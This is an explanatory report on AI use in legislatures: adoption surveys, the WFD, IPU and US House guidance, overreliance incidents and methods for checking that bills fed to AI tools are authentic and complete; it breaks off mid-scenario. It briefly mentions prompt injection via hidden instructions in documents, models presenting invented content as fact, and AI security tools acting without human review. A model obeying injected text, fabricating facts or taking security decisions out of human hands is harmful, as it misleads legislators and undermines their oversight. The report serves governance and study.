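# Oversight of AI use in legislatures: overreliance, human control of security decisions and source integrity

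## How legislatures use AI and who controls it

Legislatures around the world use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe debates, translate documents, summarise bills, answer research requests, sort mail and detect cyberattacks. Clerks, researchers and members' staff used to do most of this by hand. The results inform laws and votes, so a mistake can matter much more than it would in an ordinary office.

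Safe use of AI depends on three conditions. The documents people give to an AI system must be complete and must be authentic, meaning that the stated author or body issued them and nobody has altered them since. Staff and members must catch the system's errors. People must keep control of security decisions, meaning those that protect or expose a legislature's people, premises, systems or confidential information.

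### How a language model answers a question

Much of the recent interest comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot. Developers train a model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. When a researcher asks for a summary of a bill, the model writes its reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it, and this process does not include looking up facts.

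Retrieval lets a model answer from a collection of documents, such as all the bills of a session. Software divides the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and passes them to the model along with the question. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, gives the example of a user who asks what stage a bill has reached. A system built on the parliament's own records can reply with the committee that has the bill and what has happened to it so far, while an outside chatbot might only give its best guess.

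A hallucination is false content, such as an invented study or event, that a model presents as fact. Training makes hallucinations likely because the training data contains many descriptions of amendments but little about any one obscure amendment, so a model can produce a convincing description with no factual basis. Scoring can make the problem worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average by guessing, and developers who tune their models to such tests encourage guessing. Retrieval reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. The search can miss the relevant clause, the collection can contain last month's version of the bill, and the model can misread the correct passage.

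### What legislatures use AI for

COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* gives a detailed breakdown of how parliaments use AI. COSAC, the conference of EU-affairs committees from the European Union's parliaments, surveyed 36 parliaments and chambers in early 2026. Thirty respondents selected one or more purposes from a list.

| Purpose | Parliaments or chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
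| Research or finding information | 16 |
| Translation or multilingual access | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing citizens' correspondence | 0 |

Some of these answers seem to describe plans. The Czech lower house, for example, appears under both drafting and research, although it also told COSAC that it was still considering AI.

Transcription was not on the list, but 11 respondents brought it up in their own words. Speech-recognition software turns the audio of a sitting into text; the Italian, Polish and Dutch upper houses all use it for plenary sessions. The stakes are higher than they sound. In many legislatures the transcript becomes part of the official record, the text that the institution recognises as authoritative, and a missing "not" reverses what a minister promised. Translation carries a similar risk on a larger scale in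 India, where, as the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26* describes, parliament is using AI to make its proceedings accessible in all 22 of the country's scheduled languages. (The IPU is the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments.)

Legislatures also use AI on bills for tasks other than summaries. Both French chambers sort and classify amendments with AI. The Italian Senate runs separate programs to classify bills, recognise references to other laws and process amendments semi-automatically. For research, Estonia has built two systems that let members and staff search legislative databases for current laws, proposals and amendments, according to testimony in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the record of a US House hearing on 17 December 2025.

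The zero for citizens' correspondence is probably due as much to the question as to actual practice. COSAC asked institutions, but in many countries people write to their own member, whose office deals with the letter. There is certainly demand for help with this work. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the House hearing that Congress receives more than 81 million calls a year. IPU's *The role of AI in parliaments* describes software that classifies incoming messages, picks out urgent ones and sends each to the right person. Letting a chatbot write the answers is more sensitive. In a survey of 1,000 US citizens that the political scientist Michael Neblo presented at the same hearing, 80% said that AI chatbots were not acceptable for matters of substance.

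Some legislatures now receive so many public submissions that they would struggle to read them unaided. Brazil's Senate invites people to send questions for committee hearings. Noveck put the total at 46,000 questions across 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 across 440 hearings in 2024, a rise from about 84 questions per hearing to about 157. AI tools help the Senate's staff remove duplicates, group similar questions and highlight the ones relevant to the committee. To guard against hallucinations, Noveck advised using AI to sort and organise, and leaving decisions to people. That helps, but sorting can still affect which questions senators see, because one that the software wrongly files as a duplicate may never reach them.

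Cyber defence mostly relies on a different sort of AI, which learns normal network activity and flags departures from it. The Dutch upper house uses several such tools on its network traffic. Slovenia's National Assembly has a commercial product that detects and responds to attacks, which raises the question of how much it may do before a person reviews the situation.

### How far it has spread

Preliminary data from the IPU's latest worldwide survey indicate that 88% of parliaments now use AI in some form. The figure appears in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's summary of a May 2026 meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments. The finished survey, the World e-Parliament Report 2026, came out in November and covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, according to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page.

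The European figure is a little lower. In COSAC's survey, 27 of the 36 respondents, or three quarters, had adopted AI tools. Seventeen had adopted commercial or externally built tools and 12 had developed their own, with Finland's parliament and the European Parliament doing both. Four others were considering adoption and five had no plans. Neither survey measures how heavily parliaments use AI, so one with a single transcription tool presumably counts the same as one where everyone has an AI assistant.

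The US House of Representatives is extending access to an AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot, to all its offices. Stephanie Bice, who chairs its modernisation subcommittee, said at the December 2025 hearing that 150 member offices had licences. Those offices represent about a third of the chamber's 441 members, counting non-voting delegates. From January 2026 licences were to be available to every member, committee, leadership and support office. Availability sets only an upper limit on use of the official tool, because an office can hold a licence and hardly use it. Some staff have started to build their own tools, including ones that summarise bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026).

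Official counts also miss AI use on personal accounts. Officials at the Rome meeting called this "shadow AI" and described it as pervasive and growing, so a parliament with "no plans" to use AI may well have staff who use it daily.

Undisclosed AI use in legislatures has rarely been measured, but researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University looked for it in motions, the proposals that members submit to Sweden's Riksdag. Their paper, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), draws its baseline from motions up to mid-2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its test set from 13,565 later motions, up to 13 April 2026. Delaryd (2026) reports in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* that nearly one in ten motions in the latest session, about 300 in all, contained AI-written text, and that no politician had disclosed it. Four years earlier,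 only a handful did, according to Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026).

The exact share is somewhat uncertain because detection software makes mistakes in both directions and the researchers left out motions shorter than 2,000 characters. The trend is harder to dismiss, because a detector that often mistook human prose for a chatbot's should have raised many false alarms in the early years too. The Riksdag told COSAC that it had no team or designated staff responsible for AI and that it was still planning training for members and staff.

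### Who can set the rules

Authority inside a legislature is divided among several people and bodies. The presiding officer, usually called a speaker or president, chairs the sittings and often heads the body that runs the institution. Committees of members oversee budgets and services. A clerk or secretary general leads the permanent staff, and an IT department buys, configures and secures the systems.

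Legislatures divide responsibility for AI among these people in different ways. In 2024, the US Committee on House Administration recommended a House AI Center to the Chief Administrative Officer, the nonpartisan official responsible for the chamber's technology and services. The centre gives technical guidance and training and runs a sandbox, a secure environment in which staff can experiment. In the United Kingdom, an administration committee in the Commons and a services committee in the Lords considered the guidance on AI for members, which an online *parliamentary showcase* describes as advice for those who wish to use AI safely. By contrast, the Chancellery of the Sejm, which administers Poland's lower house, adopted rules on 14 November 2025 that bind its employees in their work. The rules apply whether a tool comes from a supplier or from the Chancellery's own developers.

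Polish staff must follow rules while British members receive advice, because nobody in a legislature has quite the power over members that a minister has over officials. A minister can order every official in a ministry to stop using a tool and discipline anyone who carries on. Voters elect members, and each member typically runs a small office with its own staff and some money to spend. At the Rome meeting, officials reported that members were buying AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any institutional contract or data-processing framework. An IT department can refuse to connect such a tool to the network, but it cannot easily stop a member from opening a chatbot on a private phone.

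Parliamentary privilege also limits outside control over how legislatures use AI. It legally protects what members say and do in proceedings and lets a house manage its own affairs. Courts and regulators that might penalise a ministry for careless use of AI are often reluctant or unable to intervene in a house's internal business, so a house that wants rules has to write and enforce them itself.

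The separation of powers has a similar effect, because a government's AI policy for its ministries normally does not bind the legislature. It also gives a small parliament a reason not to borrow an AI service that a ministry has already vetted, since the executive would then be hosting the drafts and questions of the people whose job is to scrutinise it.

IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* says that AI in a parliament needs support across political divides, and that parliaments change slowly and are prime targets for cyberattacks. But parties' interests in AI differ. The Italian Senate told COSAC that it worried about AI being misused for procedural obstruction. A tool that saves one party's staff time could help another obstruct a committee with large numbers of amendments.

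Some legislatures have not assigned responsibility for AI. Of COSAC's 36 respondents, 15 had given it to an existing department, 10 had a dedicated team, eight had nobody responsible and three were considering what to do. Only seven had trained members as well as staff. Rey quotes the World e-Parliament Report as acknowledging that accountability for AI "remains largely unaddressed", and suggests that IT teams decide on infrastructure and cybersecurity, administrators decide on technology for their own work, and members take part in decisions about AI for research, drafting or communication with voters. That seems a sensible start, but these responsibilities overlap. For example, whether an AI assistant may read every file in a member's office is both a technical and a political decision.

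AI providers hold some of the control over the models that legislatures use. One parliament at the Rome meeting had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice after a provider recently switched off its model.

### One bill summary, from text to vote

Suppose a committee finishes amending a 120-page bill in the morning and the chamber votes on it at five. A member's aide wants a one-page summary by three.

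The aide first needs the correct and complete text of the bill, because even an accurate summary of the wrong text will misrepresent the bill. The version on the legislature's website may predate the morning's amendments, and the spending figures may be in an annex stored as a separate file. A copy sent round by a lobby group may differ from the official one by a single clause.

Next the aide picks a tool and uploads the file, which is a security decision, perhaps made without noticing. Uploading the public bill carries little risk of a leak, but the aide may add the member's private notes on how to vote or an unpublished committee paper, and may use a personal chatbot account. Spain's parliament told COSAC that it must train staff not to upload non-public documents to platforms that can use them to train their models. An official assistant carries a related risk, because someone decided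 months earlier which files it may read. The IPU warns that an assistant with access to unpublished committee material could inadvertently include it in a text, in breach of parliamentary rules.

When software uses retrieval to summarize a bill, it may pass only some passages to the model and leave out, for example, an exemption in clause 87. The model's summary will still read clearly and confidently, and it might also change "may" to "must" or give a starting date from an older law. A document from outside can do worse damage if somebody has hidden instructions to the model in its text, an attack called prompt injection.

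The aide is best placed to catch these errors because the bill is still open on the screen. But checking a page of claims against 120 pages of law takes time, and the aide used the model to save time. Accepting a wrong statement that a check would have exposed is overreliance, and the error becomes harder to spot as the summary is passed on. A colleague cuts the page to three bullet points for the member's briefing, and another office asks for a copy. By four o'clock, nobody receiving the summary knows that a model wrote the first draft or which version of the bill it used, and someone may paste the summary into another AI tool as though it were the source.

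The member votes at five and is responsible for that vote; no rule about AI shifts the responsibility onto the software. The official record will include the bill and the vote, but most likely won't mention the summary that informed the vote. If the summary was wrong about clause 87, the member may first learn of the error from a constituent affected by the clause.

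## What the guidance documents require

Since 2023, groups of experts, the IPU and several parliaments have published guidelines, principles and codes for using AI in legislatures. Most of these are soft law, which a parliament may follow, adapt or ignore. A few administrations have adopted rules that bind their staff. The best-documented case is the US House of Representatives. Its rules provide for heavy penalties, but many of its staff don't know the rules, and nobody appears to have enforced them.

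### Who wrote the documents, and with what force

*Guidelines on the Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest of the main documents, is a preliminary set of ethical and operational principles. A technical working group drew it up at a conference on legislative technology in Brasília on 13 and 14 April 2023. The document's central idea is that any AI in a parliament must serve the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It gives general guidance from which parliaments could gradually develop their own rules.

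*Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, edited by Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024), built on that text. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, published it in July 2024. A group of 22 scholars and practitioners from 16 countries drafted its 40 guidelines between September 2023 and April 2024. They reviewed earlier work, held a workshop and had ChatGPT generate guidelines to compare with their own. They struggled to agree on everything, and the editors call the result a compromise. The WFD guidelines have no legal force, and the editors leave each parliament to set its own limits and priorities. A disclaimer attributes the views to the authors rather than to WFD or the UK government.

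The IPU published guidelines under almost the same title in December 2024. According to IPU's *About the Guidelines*, they grew out of a panel that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies convened in April 2024, and nearly all of the 26 contributors worked for parliaments. IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) reflect that background, running to more than 170 pages and covering data quality, cyberattacks and project management in much more depth than WFD's guidelines do. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary.

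The Kuala Lumpur Declaration of November 2025 made 13 recommendations to parliaments on responsible AI. On 18 April 2026, a committee of IPU members meeting in Istanbul called on parliaments to carry them out. Its motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), has four points, mostly about AI policy for society at large, exchanges between parliaments and international negotiations. Only the end of the fourth point addresses parliaments' own use of AI, urging them to "adopt and use AI tools responsibly within their institutions". The motion is not binding and contains nothing specific on source documents, overreliance or security decisions.

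In February 2024, the Italian Chamber of Deputies' Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities published principles for using AI to support parliamentary work. Fitsilis and colleagues describe them as comparable to their own, which include human oversight and the autonomy of the decision-maker. The Chamber then adopted a code of conduct for generative AI. According to a passage quoted by the IPU, the code took account of the committee's principles, a national plan for public-sector IT, a G7 code for advanced AI systems and international guidelines on secure AI development. High-level principles are probably most useful as a basis for instructions that an administration can give its employees.

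The US House took a similar step within about five months. In March 2024 the Committee on House Administration (2024) held a private roundtable with the chamber's officers and four outside experts, including one from the Defense Department and one from NIST, the federal standards agency. In April it published five guardrails, on human oversight, clear policies, testing, transparency and training. The committee kept them general so that offices could fit them to their own practices. In a footnote it disclosed that its staff had used an AI tool partway through drafting to help with clarity and brevity.

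The Committee on House Administration had been asking for a full AI policy since August 2023. The policy, House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8), took effect on 28 August 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. The Chief Administrative Officer reviews each AI tool for a specific purpose, and the committee then decides whether to approve it. Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024) reported that the House withheld the text because its cybersecurity recommendations were sensitive. Outsiders know the contents from official summaries and internal documents obtained by journalists. The committee says the policy speeds approval of some uses, such as assistive technology, bans others, such as deepfakes made without the subject's permission, and requires a full review at least once a year.

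In January 2025 the House cited HITPOL 8 in an order in the resolution that adopted its rules. The order, quoted in Harris's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, directs the committee and House officers to "continue efforts to integrate artificial intelligence technologies" into the chamber's work. It also requires them to incorporate guardrails and principles from HITPOL 8 to guide members and offices that choose to use AI. The order therefore promotes adoption at least as strongly as caution. Such orders last for a single Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, so this one ends in January 2027.

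Among other legislatures, the Sejm has rules that bind its administration's employees, while the UK Parliament's guidance for members is advisory. The US Senate introduced a framework in October 2025 that separates AI tools for non-sensitive data from tools for official Senate data, but it has not published the text either. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that accountability is very difficult because neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval. The IPU also lists guidelines for employees of Canada's House of Commons, guidelines at the European Parliament on publicly available AI tools, and a transparency statement from the department that serves Australia's Senate. The Australian statement follows the national government's policy on responsible AI, so a parliamentary department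 can evidently choose to follow the executive's rules.

### Three WFD guidelines in detail

Each WFD guideline has a title, a reason it matters, any known examples and advice on implementation. Three of the guidelines correspond closely to source integrity, overreliance and human control of security decisions.

Guideline 3.6 reads: "Make sure that AI cannot replace original source material with synthetic data". AI output may supplement a parliament's documents but must not replace them, and legislative, procedural and administrative records must stay unaltered over time. Fitsilis and colleagues envisage ransomware that uses AI to encrypt and overwrite parliamentary data, and they recommend strict guidelines and workflows that prioritise human oversight. This remedy seems poorly matched to the threat, because a parliament hit by ransomware needs a clean backup more than a workflow.

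Guideline 3.6 also covers only part of source integrity. It protects original documents from AI but doesn't require the aide to check that the bill is authentic or that the spending annex is attached. Guideline 4.2 comes closer because it includes data-quality checks and regular audits to keep the data that AI systems use accurate, complete and secure. The working group found no comprehensive protocol of that kind in any parliament.

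The title of guideline 3.7, "Recognise that an overreliance on AI may be risky", requires only that a parliament acknowledge the risk. The guideline's advice is to be vigilant about complacency, keep people involved in decisions and not trust language models unconditionally. Its most concrete suggestion is to hold regular surveys and feedback sessions on how staff and members perceive AI. Anyone can verify that a survey took place, but surveys of this kind measure attitudes, and a researcher who says they are sceptical of chatbots may still miss a wrong date in an AI-generated summary.

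Guideline 3.9, "Ensure security decisions are made by humans", is the firmest of the three. Under it, AI may help to detect threats, but parliaments should adopt rules of procedure and protocols that require AI systems to pass security decisions to human operators. An auditor could check whether a parliament has such rules and use the system's logs to check whether it passes these decisions on.

It is unclear which decisions the rule covers. The guideline's title refers to all security decisions, but its implementation advice reserves only "critical security judgments" for people, and it defines neither term. If AI software detects suspicious traffic overnight and cuts one laptop off from the network without a person's involvement, that breaches the rule as worded in the title but may be acceptable under the advice, since losing one laptop for a few hours is hardly critical.

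### Testable duties and calls for vigilance

A duty is testable if someone outside the office could tell from the evidence whether the office had fulfilled it. The four most detailed texts differ a good deal in how testable their duties are, and they differ most on what follows a breach.

| | WFD guidelines | IPU guidelines | House guardrails | House AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | AI must not replace originals | Data must be complete, consistent and correct; staff test samples | Offices monitor data going into and out of AI | AI may not finalise legislation |
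| Overreliance | Recognise the risk; survey staff and members | Train users, collect feedback, check output often | Train users in AI's limits | No published general duty to check output |
| Security decisions | People make them, under rules of procedure | Oversight depends on each system's risk | People make decisions with significant impact | Provisions not public |
| Who must act | "Parliament" | Managers, technical staff and a named post or body | Each House office | Users, the Chief Administrative Officer and the committee |
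| What counts as compliance | Not defined | Meeting criteria that each parliament sets | Not defined | Using approved tools for approved purposes and avoiding banned uses |
| After a breach | Nothing | Parliament can withdraw the system | Nothing | Loss of AI access, suspension, dismissal, even fines or prison; no known case |

The IPU guidelines contain the most useful test in any of the voluntary texts. The guidelines recommend that a parliament set clear, measurable criteria for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by an AI system, assess the system against them, and give a specific post or body the authority to withdraw it if it fails. An auditor can ask who holds that authority and when they last used it. But each parliament writes its own criteria, so a parliament with lax criteria can still pass the test.

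The IPU is also fairly precise about source material. It considers information complete if nothing is missing and it has enough breadth and depth for the task, and free from errors to the extent that it agrees with a source that staff assume to be correct. It says staff should write validation rules and regularly test samples against them. These instructions suit a database better than the aide's bill, because software can report that a vote's date field is empty but may not detect that a PDF lacks an annex.

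The IPU's guidance on overreliance is looser. It describes automation bias as valuing an algorithm's conclusions above human analysis, and gives the example of drivers who follow satellite navigation to the wrong place. It recommends training, a digital channel for users to report problems, and more frequent human checks on AI-generated content, but doesn't specify how frequent the checks should be or how many errors they should catch. Unlike WFD, the IPU lets parliaments choose among three models of human supervision for security according to risk, because having a person approve every decision is not always feasible for fast systems.

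The House guardrails mix firm and soft wording, sometimes in the same paragraph. Keeping an accurate inventory of AI tools and testing a tool before deployment are duties that can be checked. But on transparency, the Committee on House Administration wrote only that "there should be considerations for disclosing" AI's part in drafting legislation, so an office that considered disclosure and decided against it would comply.

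The House policy is stricter. According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), staff may not put sensitive material such as constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Anyone who can see the chat history can check whether staff uploaded constituents' data, but the ban on finalising legislation is harder to apply. AI may help to write a bill as long as a person makes the final edits, and an aide who changes one comma in a chatbot's draft has arguably done that.

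In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that a staff member had copied from the chatbot Claude. The summary, which went into the public record, began with the meaningless phrase "increasing example specific factors" and still included the chatbot's time stamp. This was a clear case of overreliance, since anyone who had read the first line would have caught the mistake, but The Washington Post found that it broke no House rule. The rules covered what staff could do with AI but didn't make anyone responsible for reading the result.

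Where the House does have a rule, enforcement seems to depend on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen members and staff. Most of the staff said they did not know the rules, and no one interviewed knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking them. The House's Chief Administrative Officer would not comment on enforcement, so some cases may have stayed private, but penalties that staff have never heard of are unlikely to deter them.

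### What has appeared since WFD found no examples

In 2024 the WFD group wrote "There are no known examples" under several guidelines, including those on source material, monitoring AI systems and their output, and agreeing a minimum level of accuracy before accepting a system. It also found no specific regulation of AI use inside parliaments. The House now has a policy and the Sejm has rules, but progress on source material, monitoring and minimum accuracy has been less even.

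Some narrow rules now cover source material. The House's ban on finalising legislation with AI gives some protection to the text that becomes law. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, which offices in Congress can adapt, prohibits fabricated quotes, statistics and sources. Fabricated sources are easy to detect, because anyone can check whether a cited report exists. Neither rule would help an aide notice that the bill on a website predates that morning's amendments.

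Monitoring has advanced further, though mostly through lists. The House policy requires an inventory of AI uses, as the Committee on House Administration (2024) reported that autumn. In 2023 the committee had already begun requiring the offices and agencies it supervises to disclose their AI uses, and it published regular reports on those uses. Fitsilis and colleagues cited these reports as an example of informing the public but recorded no example of monitoring. That distinction is reasonable, because an inventory shows that an office summarises bills with AI but not how often the summaries are wrong.

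Senator Elissa Slotkin's office comes closer to monitoring the output. Under a recent policy, her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to produce final products such as speeches. They must take training, and the office does unannounced spot checks. This is only one office out of 535, and it has not published what the checks found, but it shows that a small team can check its own output.

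The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan research, has experimented with AI summaries of bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, discussed the work at a House hearing in June 2026. According to Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), the agency found that current models fell short. The agency must have had some standard for an acceptable summary to reach that finding, and having one is most of what the WFD guideline on accuracy calls for. The guideline also calls for the people who rely on the summaries to agree to the standard beforehand, and it advises weighing different kinds of error separately. For example, a summary that invents a tax rise may do more or less damage than one that omits a real tax rise.

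### Flexible guidance or binding rules

One argument for flexible guidance is that parliaments differ widely. The IPU wrote its guidance both for legislatures with advanced digital systems and for small ones just starting to digitise. A rule requiring independent testing of every AI tool might be manageable for the US House but could stop a small parliament from using transcription software at all.

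Detailed rules also date quickly. In February 2024 the House's Chief Administrative Officer stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus and left offices to buy it themselves, and in March announced the removal of the commercial version of Copilot from House computers. By the summer of 2025 the House was buying 6,000 Copilot licences. A rule that named the permitted tools would have needed repeated rewriting. The Committee on House Administration also discovered that suppliers were adding AI to software the House had already approved, so staff could use it without visiting a chatbot's website. A rule about chatbots would not have covered this software, and the committee turned to software purchases.

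Members' independence is another reason for restraint. The IT departments in Congress avoid telling offices exactly how to use approved tools because they want members to decide what their own staff may do, a POPVOX Foundation trainer explained on a website of AEI, a Washington think tank. This has led to confusion about appropriate uses and a shortage of training.

People who favour binding rules can reply that voluntary restraint puts careful offices at a disadvantage. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI told The Washington Post that other offices had an unfair advantage, and that hers "could churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with the technology. Such an office has a reason to relax its standards whenever a rival does. A common rule removes that reason if people obey it.

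External law is unlikely to replace this guidance, given parliamentary privilege. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, but Fitsilis and colleagues found that it placed no additional obligations on parliaments' own use of AI.

The House already has binding rules with severe penalties, yet a former senior Republican staff member told The Washington Post that his office "just had a free-for-all". Making the WFD or IPU guidelines compulsory as they stand would probably achieve little, because nobody can enforce a duty to be vigilant. A binding rule works only if staff know about it, breaches are recognisable and someone's job includes looking for them.

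Rapid technical change is a good reason not to make lists of tools binding, but a much weaker reason not to impose duties that apply to any tool. Whatever AI tool staff use, a parliament could require them to keep the original document with any AI summary and to record who checked the summary before it left the office. The parliament could leave the choice of tools to guidance that it revises every year, as the House already does with its policy. Publishing the rules, with any sensitive cybersecurity provisions in a separate annex, would also help new staff and constituents find out what they are.

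## Checking that source documents are authentic and complete

Source integrity means that the documents staff give to an AI tool are authentic (genuine and unaltered) and complete (with no required document, page, annex or amendment missing), and that AI output never overwrites the official record. WFD's guideline 3.6 covers only the last of these three conditions.

Each condition can fail on its own. A lobbyist's copy of a bill may be complete but not authentic because one clause has been altered. If the official PDF of the same bill is missing its spending annex, it is authentic but incomplete. Even when a clerk gives an AI tool authentic and complete documents, the clerk can still lose the original record by saving the tool's tidied version over the only copy of a committee's minutes.

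Checking that a document is authentic and complete doesn't show that its contents are true. If a trade association tells a committee that a bill will destroy 40,000 jobs, its letter is authentic even if the real figure is 400, and the committee should keep the letter as it arrived. The same applies to a genuine submission that cites studies a chatbot invented. The official record often has to preserve false statements. If a minister gives the chamber a wrong figure, the transcript should include it, and software that quietly corrected it would damage the record.

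### The gap in the online Constitution

For about two days in August 2025, the US Library of Congress's *Constitution Annotated* website was missing everything in Article I of the Constitution after the clause on raising armies. The missing text included the rest of Section 8, on the powers of Congress; Section 9, which limits when the government may suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court; and Section 10, which restricts the states. The website presents the Constitution with notes on how the courts have interpreted it, and had almost 15 million visitors in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 41,000 a day.

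The Library's inspector general, Benoit, traced the gap to one missing tag (*Review of the August 2025 Constitution Annotated (CONAN) Website Display Error*, 2026). On 4 August a staff member added notes on recent Supreme Court decisions. A link in the notes lacked a topic tag, a label the website's software needs to process a page, so the software left out the rest of the article. Members of the public reported the gap on 5 August, and technicians uploaded a corrected file that afternoon. The next day staff accidentally overwrote it with the faulty file at 10:57 am and again at 12:06 pm.

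The Library closed the incident at 4:45 pm on 6 August. Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025) reported that the text was back by about 2 pm, so it may have reappeared before staff finished their work. Benoit found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence, but her review was informal and not an audit to government standards. *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website* (Putterman, 2025) pointed out that the omission did not change US law.

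AI didn't cause the error, but an AI tool that read the page during those two days would have received a genuine page from an official publisher with a large part of the text missing. A chatbot asked about habeas corpus would probably still have answered correctly, because its training data contains many copies of the Constitution. But that data wouldn't include an amendment that a committee agreed this morning, so the chatbot couldn't make up for missing text in the same way.

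Comparing the page with a second official copy would have exposed the gap at once. 404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished* noted that the National Archives' website still showed the whole document. The Library's own safeguards were weaker because staff previewed changes on a test server that did not always match the public site. One of them told the inspector general's office that the server "crashes a lot". The Library has since updated the rules its software uses to check each file's structure.

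### Following a document from publisher to model

A document can be altered or lose text at any point between the publisher and the AI model, so staff need several checks. The first is to get the text from the body responsible for issuing it rather than from a search result, a news site or a forwarded attachment. For EU law, this is the Publications Office, which describes its core task in *Leveraging AI to make EU law more easily discoverable, understandable and accessible* as authenticating and publishing the law, "giving it legal effect". For a bill, it is usually the chamber's document service or the committee's clerk.

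Official publishers can be late, though. At the height of the US budget season, subcommittees often email spending bills to interested parties or post them on their own websites. The Library of Congress waits for the official version from the Government Publishing Office before it adds a bill to Congress.gov. By then the committee has often approved the text, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026) of a March meeting. The Senate sometimes votes on bills that the public cannot yet see, according to the coalition's recap of the June 2026 meeting.

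An aide may therefore have to choose between an outdated official text and a current one with no formal proof of origin. For a vote that afternoon, the current text is usually the better choice. The aide should get it directly from the committee's staff, note who sent it and when, and compare it with the updated official version once it is published.

A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters; SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If a publisher lists the hash of a bill, an aide can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and check that they match. The Government Publishing Office's *Authentication of Publications in GPO's System of Online Access* (2020) requires the agency to protect its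 online content with such hashes, which it calls checksums.

A matching hash doesn't show that the publisher's original file was correct. A hash is also not much use if it arrives in the same email as the bill, because anyone who altered the bill could have computed a new one. A Word file and a PDF will have different hashes even if their text is identical. A hash check would probably not have caught the missing text in the website's copy of the Constitution, because the website's software received the file and then failed to process all of it.

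A digital signature adds proof of who issued the file. The publisher's software computes a hash of the document and signs it with a secret key. The reader's software checks the signature with a matching public key, which a digital certificate links to the publisher. As long as the cryptography is sound and the publisher has kept its key secret, a valid signature shows that the publisher issued the file and nobody has changed it since.

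The Government Publishing Office (GPO) digitally signs its PDFs and puts an eagle seal on them. A reader who opens one in Adobe's software can click the seal to verify the signature, but GPO's instructions show several ways to lose this protection. A web browser may open the PDF without checking its signature. Text copied into another document no longer carries the signature. If an aide prints the PDF to a new file to add comments, the new file still displays the seal but has no signature, so the seal alone is weak evidence that a document is authentic.

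A signature on last month's bill remains valid after the committee amends it, so staff also need the version and date to tell whether a text is current. A bill normally has a label for its stage, such as "as introduced" or "as reported", and a date or print number. For a law, staff need the date on which the text applied. The UK's official statute website, legislation.gov.uk, holds separate versions of an act for different dates and, where the law differs, for different parts of the country. These labels can be wrong, and "latest available" means only the latest version the publisher has. For a bill in committee, the clerk's list of agreed amendments is a better guide.

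Structured legal formats allow software to do some of these checks automatically. Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for parliamentary and legal documents, uses tags to mark which words form a clause, a heading or a footnote. It gives separate identifiers to a law as a whole, to each version of it in each language, and to each file containing a version. The file can also record when a provision took effect and list its attachments. Software can then detect that the clause numbers jump from 86 to 88, or that the text refers to an Annex II that isn't there. The United States has a related format, USLM, and the Government Publishing Office's *Developer Hub* offers tagged text of congressional bills back to 2013.

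Tags describe a document's structure, so a file can pass every structural test even if it has "may" where the bill should have "must". Tags also introduce errors of their own, as the Library of Congress discovered. A Government Publishing Office specialist advised the Library to write stricter rules so that editors would see these errors before publication and rely less on manual review.

The remaining check, reconciliation, compares a list of the files and pages staff received with a record of what the AI tool read. It is the only check below that catches a scan the software could not read.

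| Check | Altered clause | Last week's version | Missing annex | Unreadable scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official publisher | Avoids most cases | Can miss it | Can miss it | Misses it |
| Hash | Catches it, given a trusted hash | Misses it if the hash is also old | Misses it if the annex is a separate file | Misses it |
| Digital signature | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it if the annex is a separate file | Misses it |
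| Version and date | Misses it | Catches it if the label is right | Misses it | Misses it |
| Structured format | Misses it | Catches it if the file has correct dates | Catches it if the file lists or mentions the annex | Misses it |
| Reconciliation | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the annex is on the list | Catches it |

### A committee with 600 submissions

Suppose a committee asks the public about a bill and receives 600 submissions. Staff use an AI tool to group them by theme and count supporters and opponents. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes a trial tool that the House of Lords has developed for a similar purpose, summarising the written evidence its committees receive.

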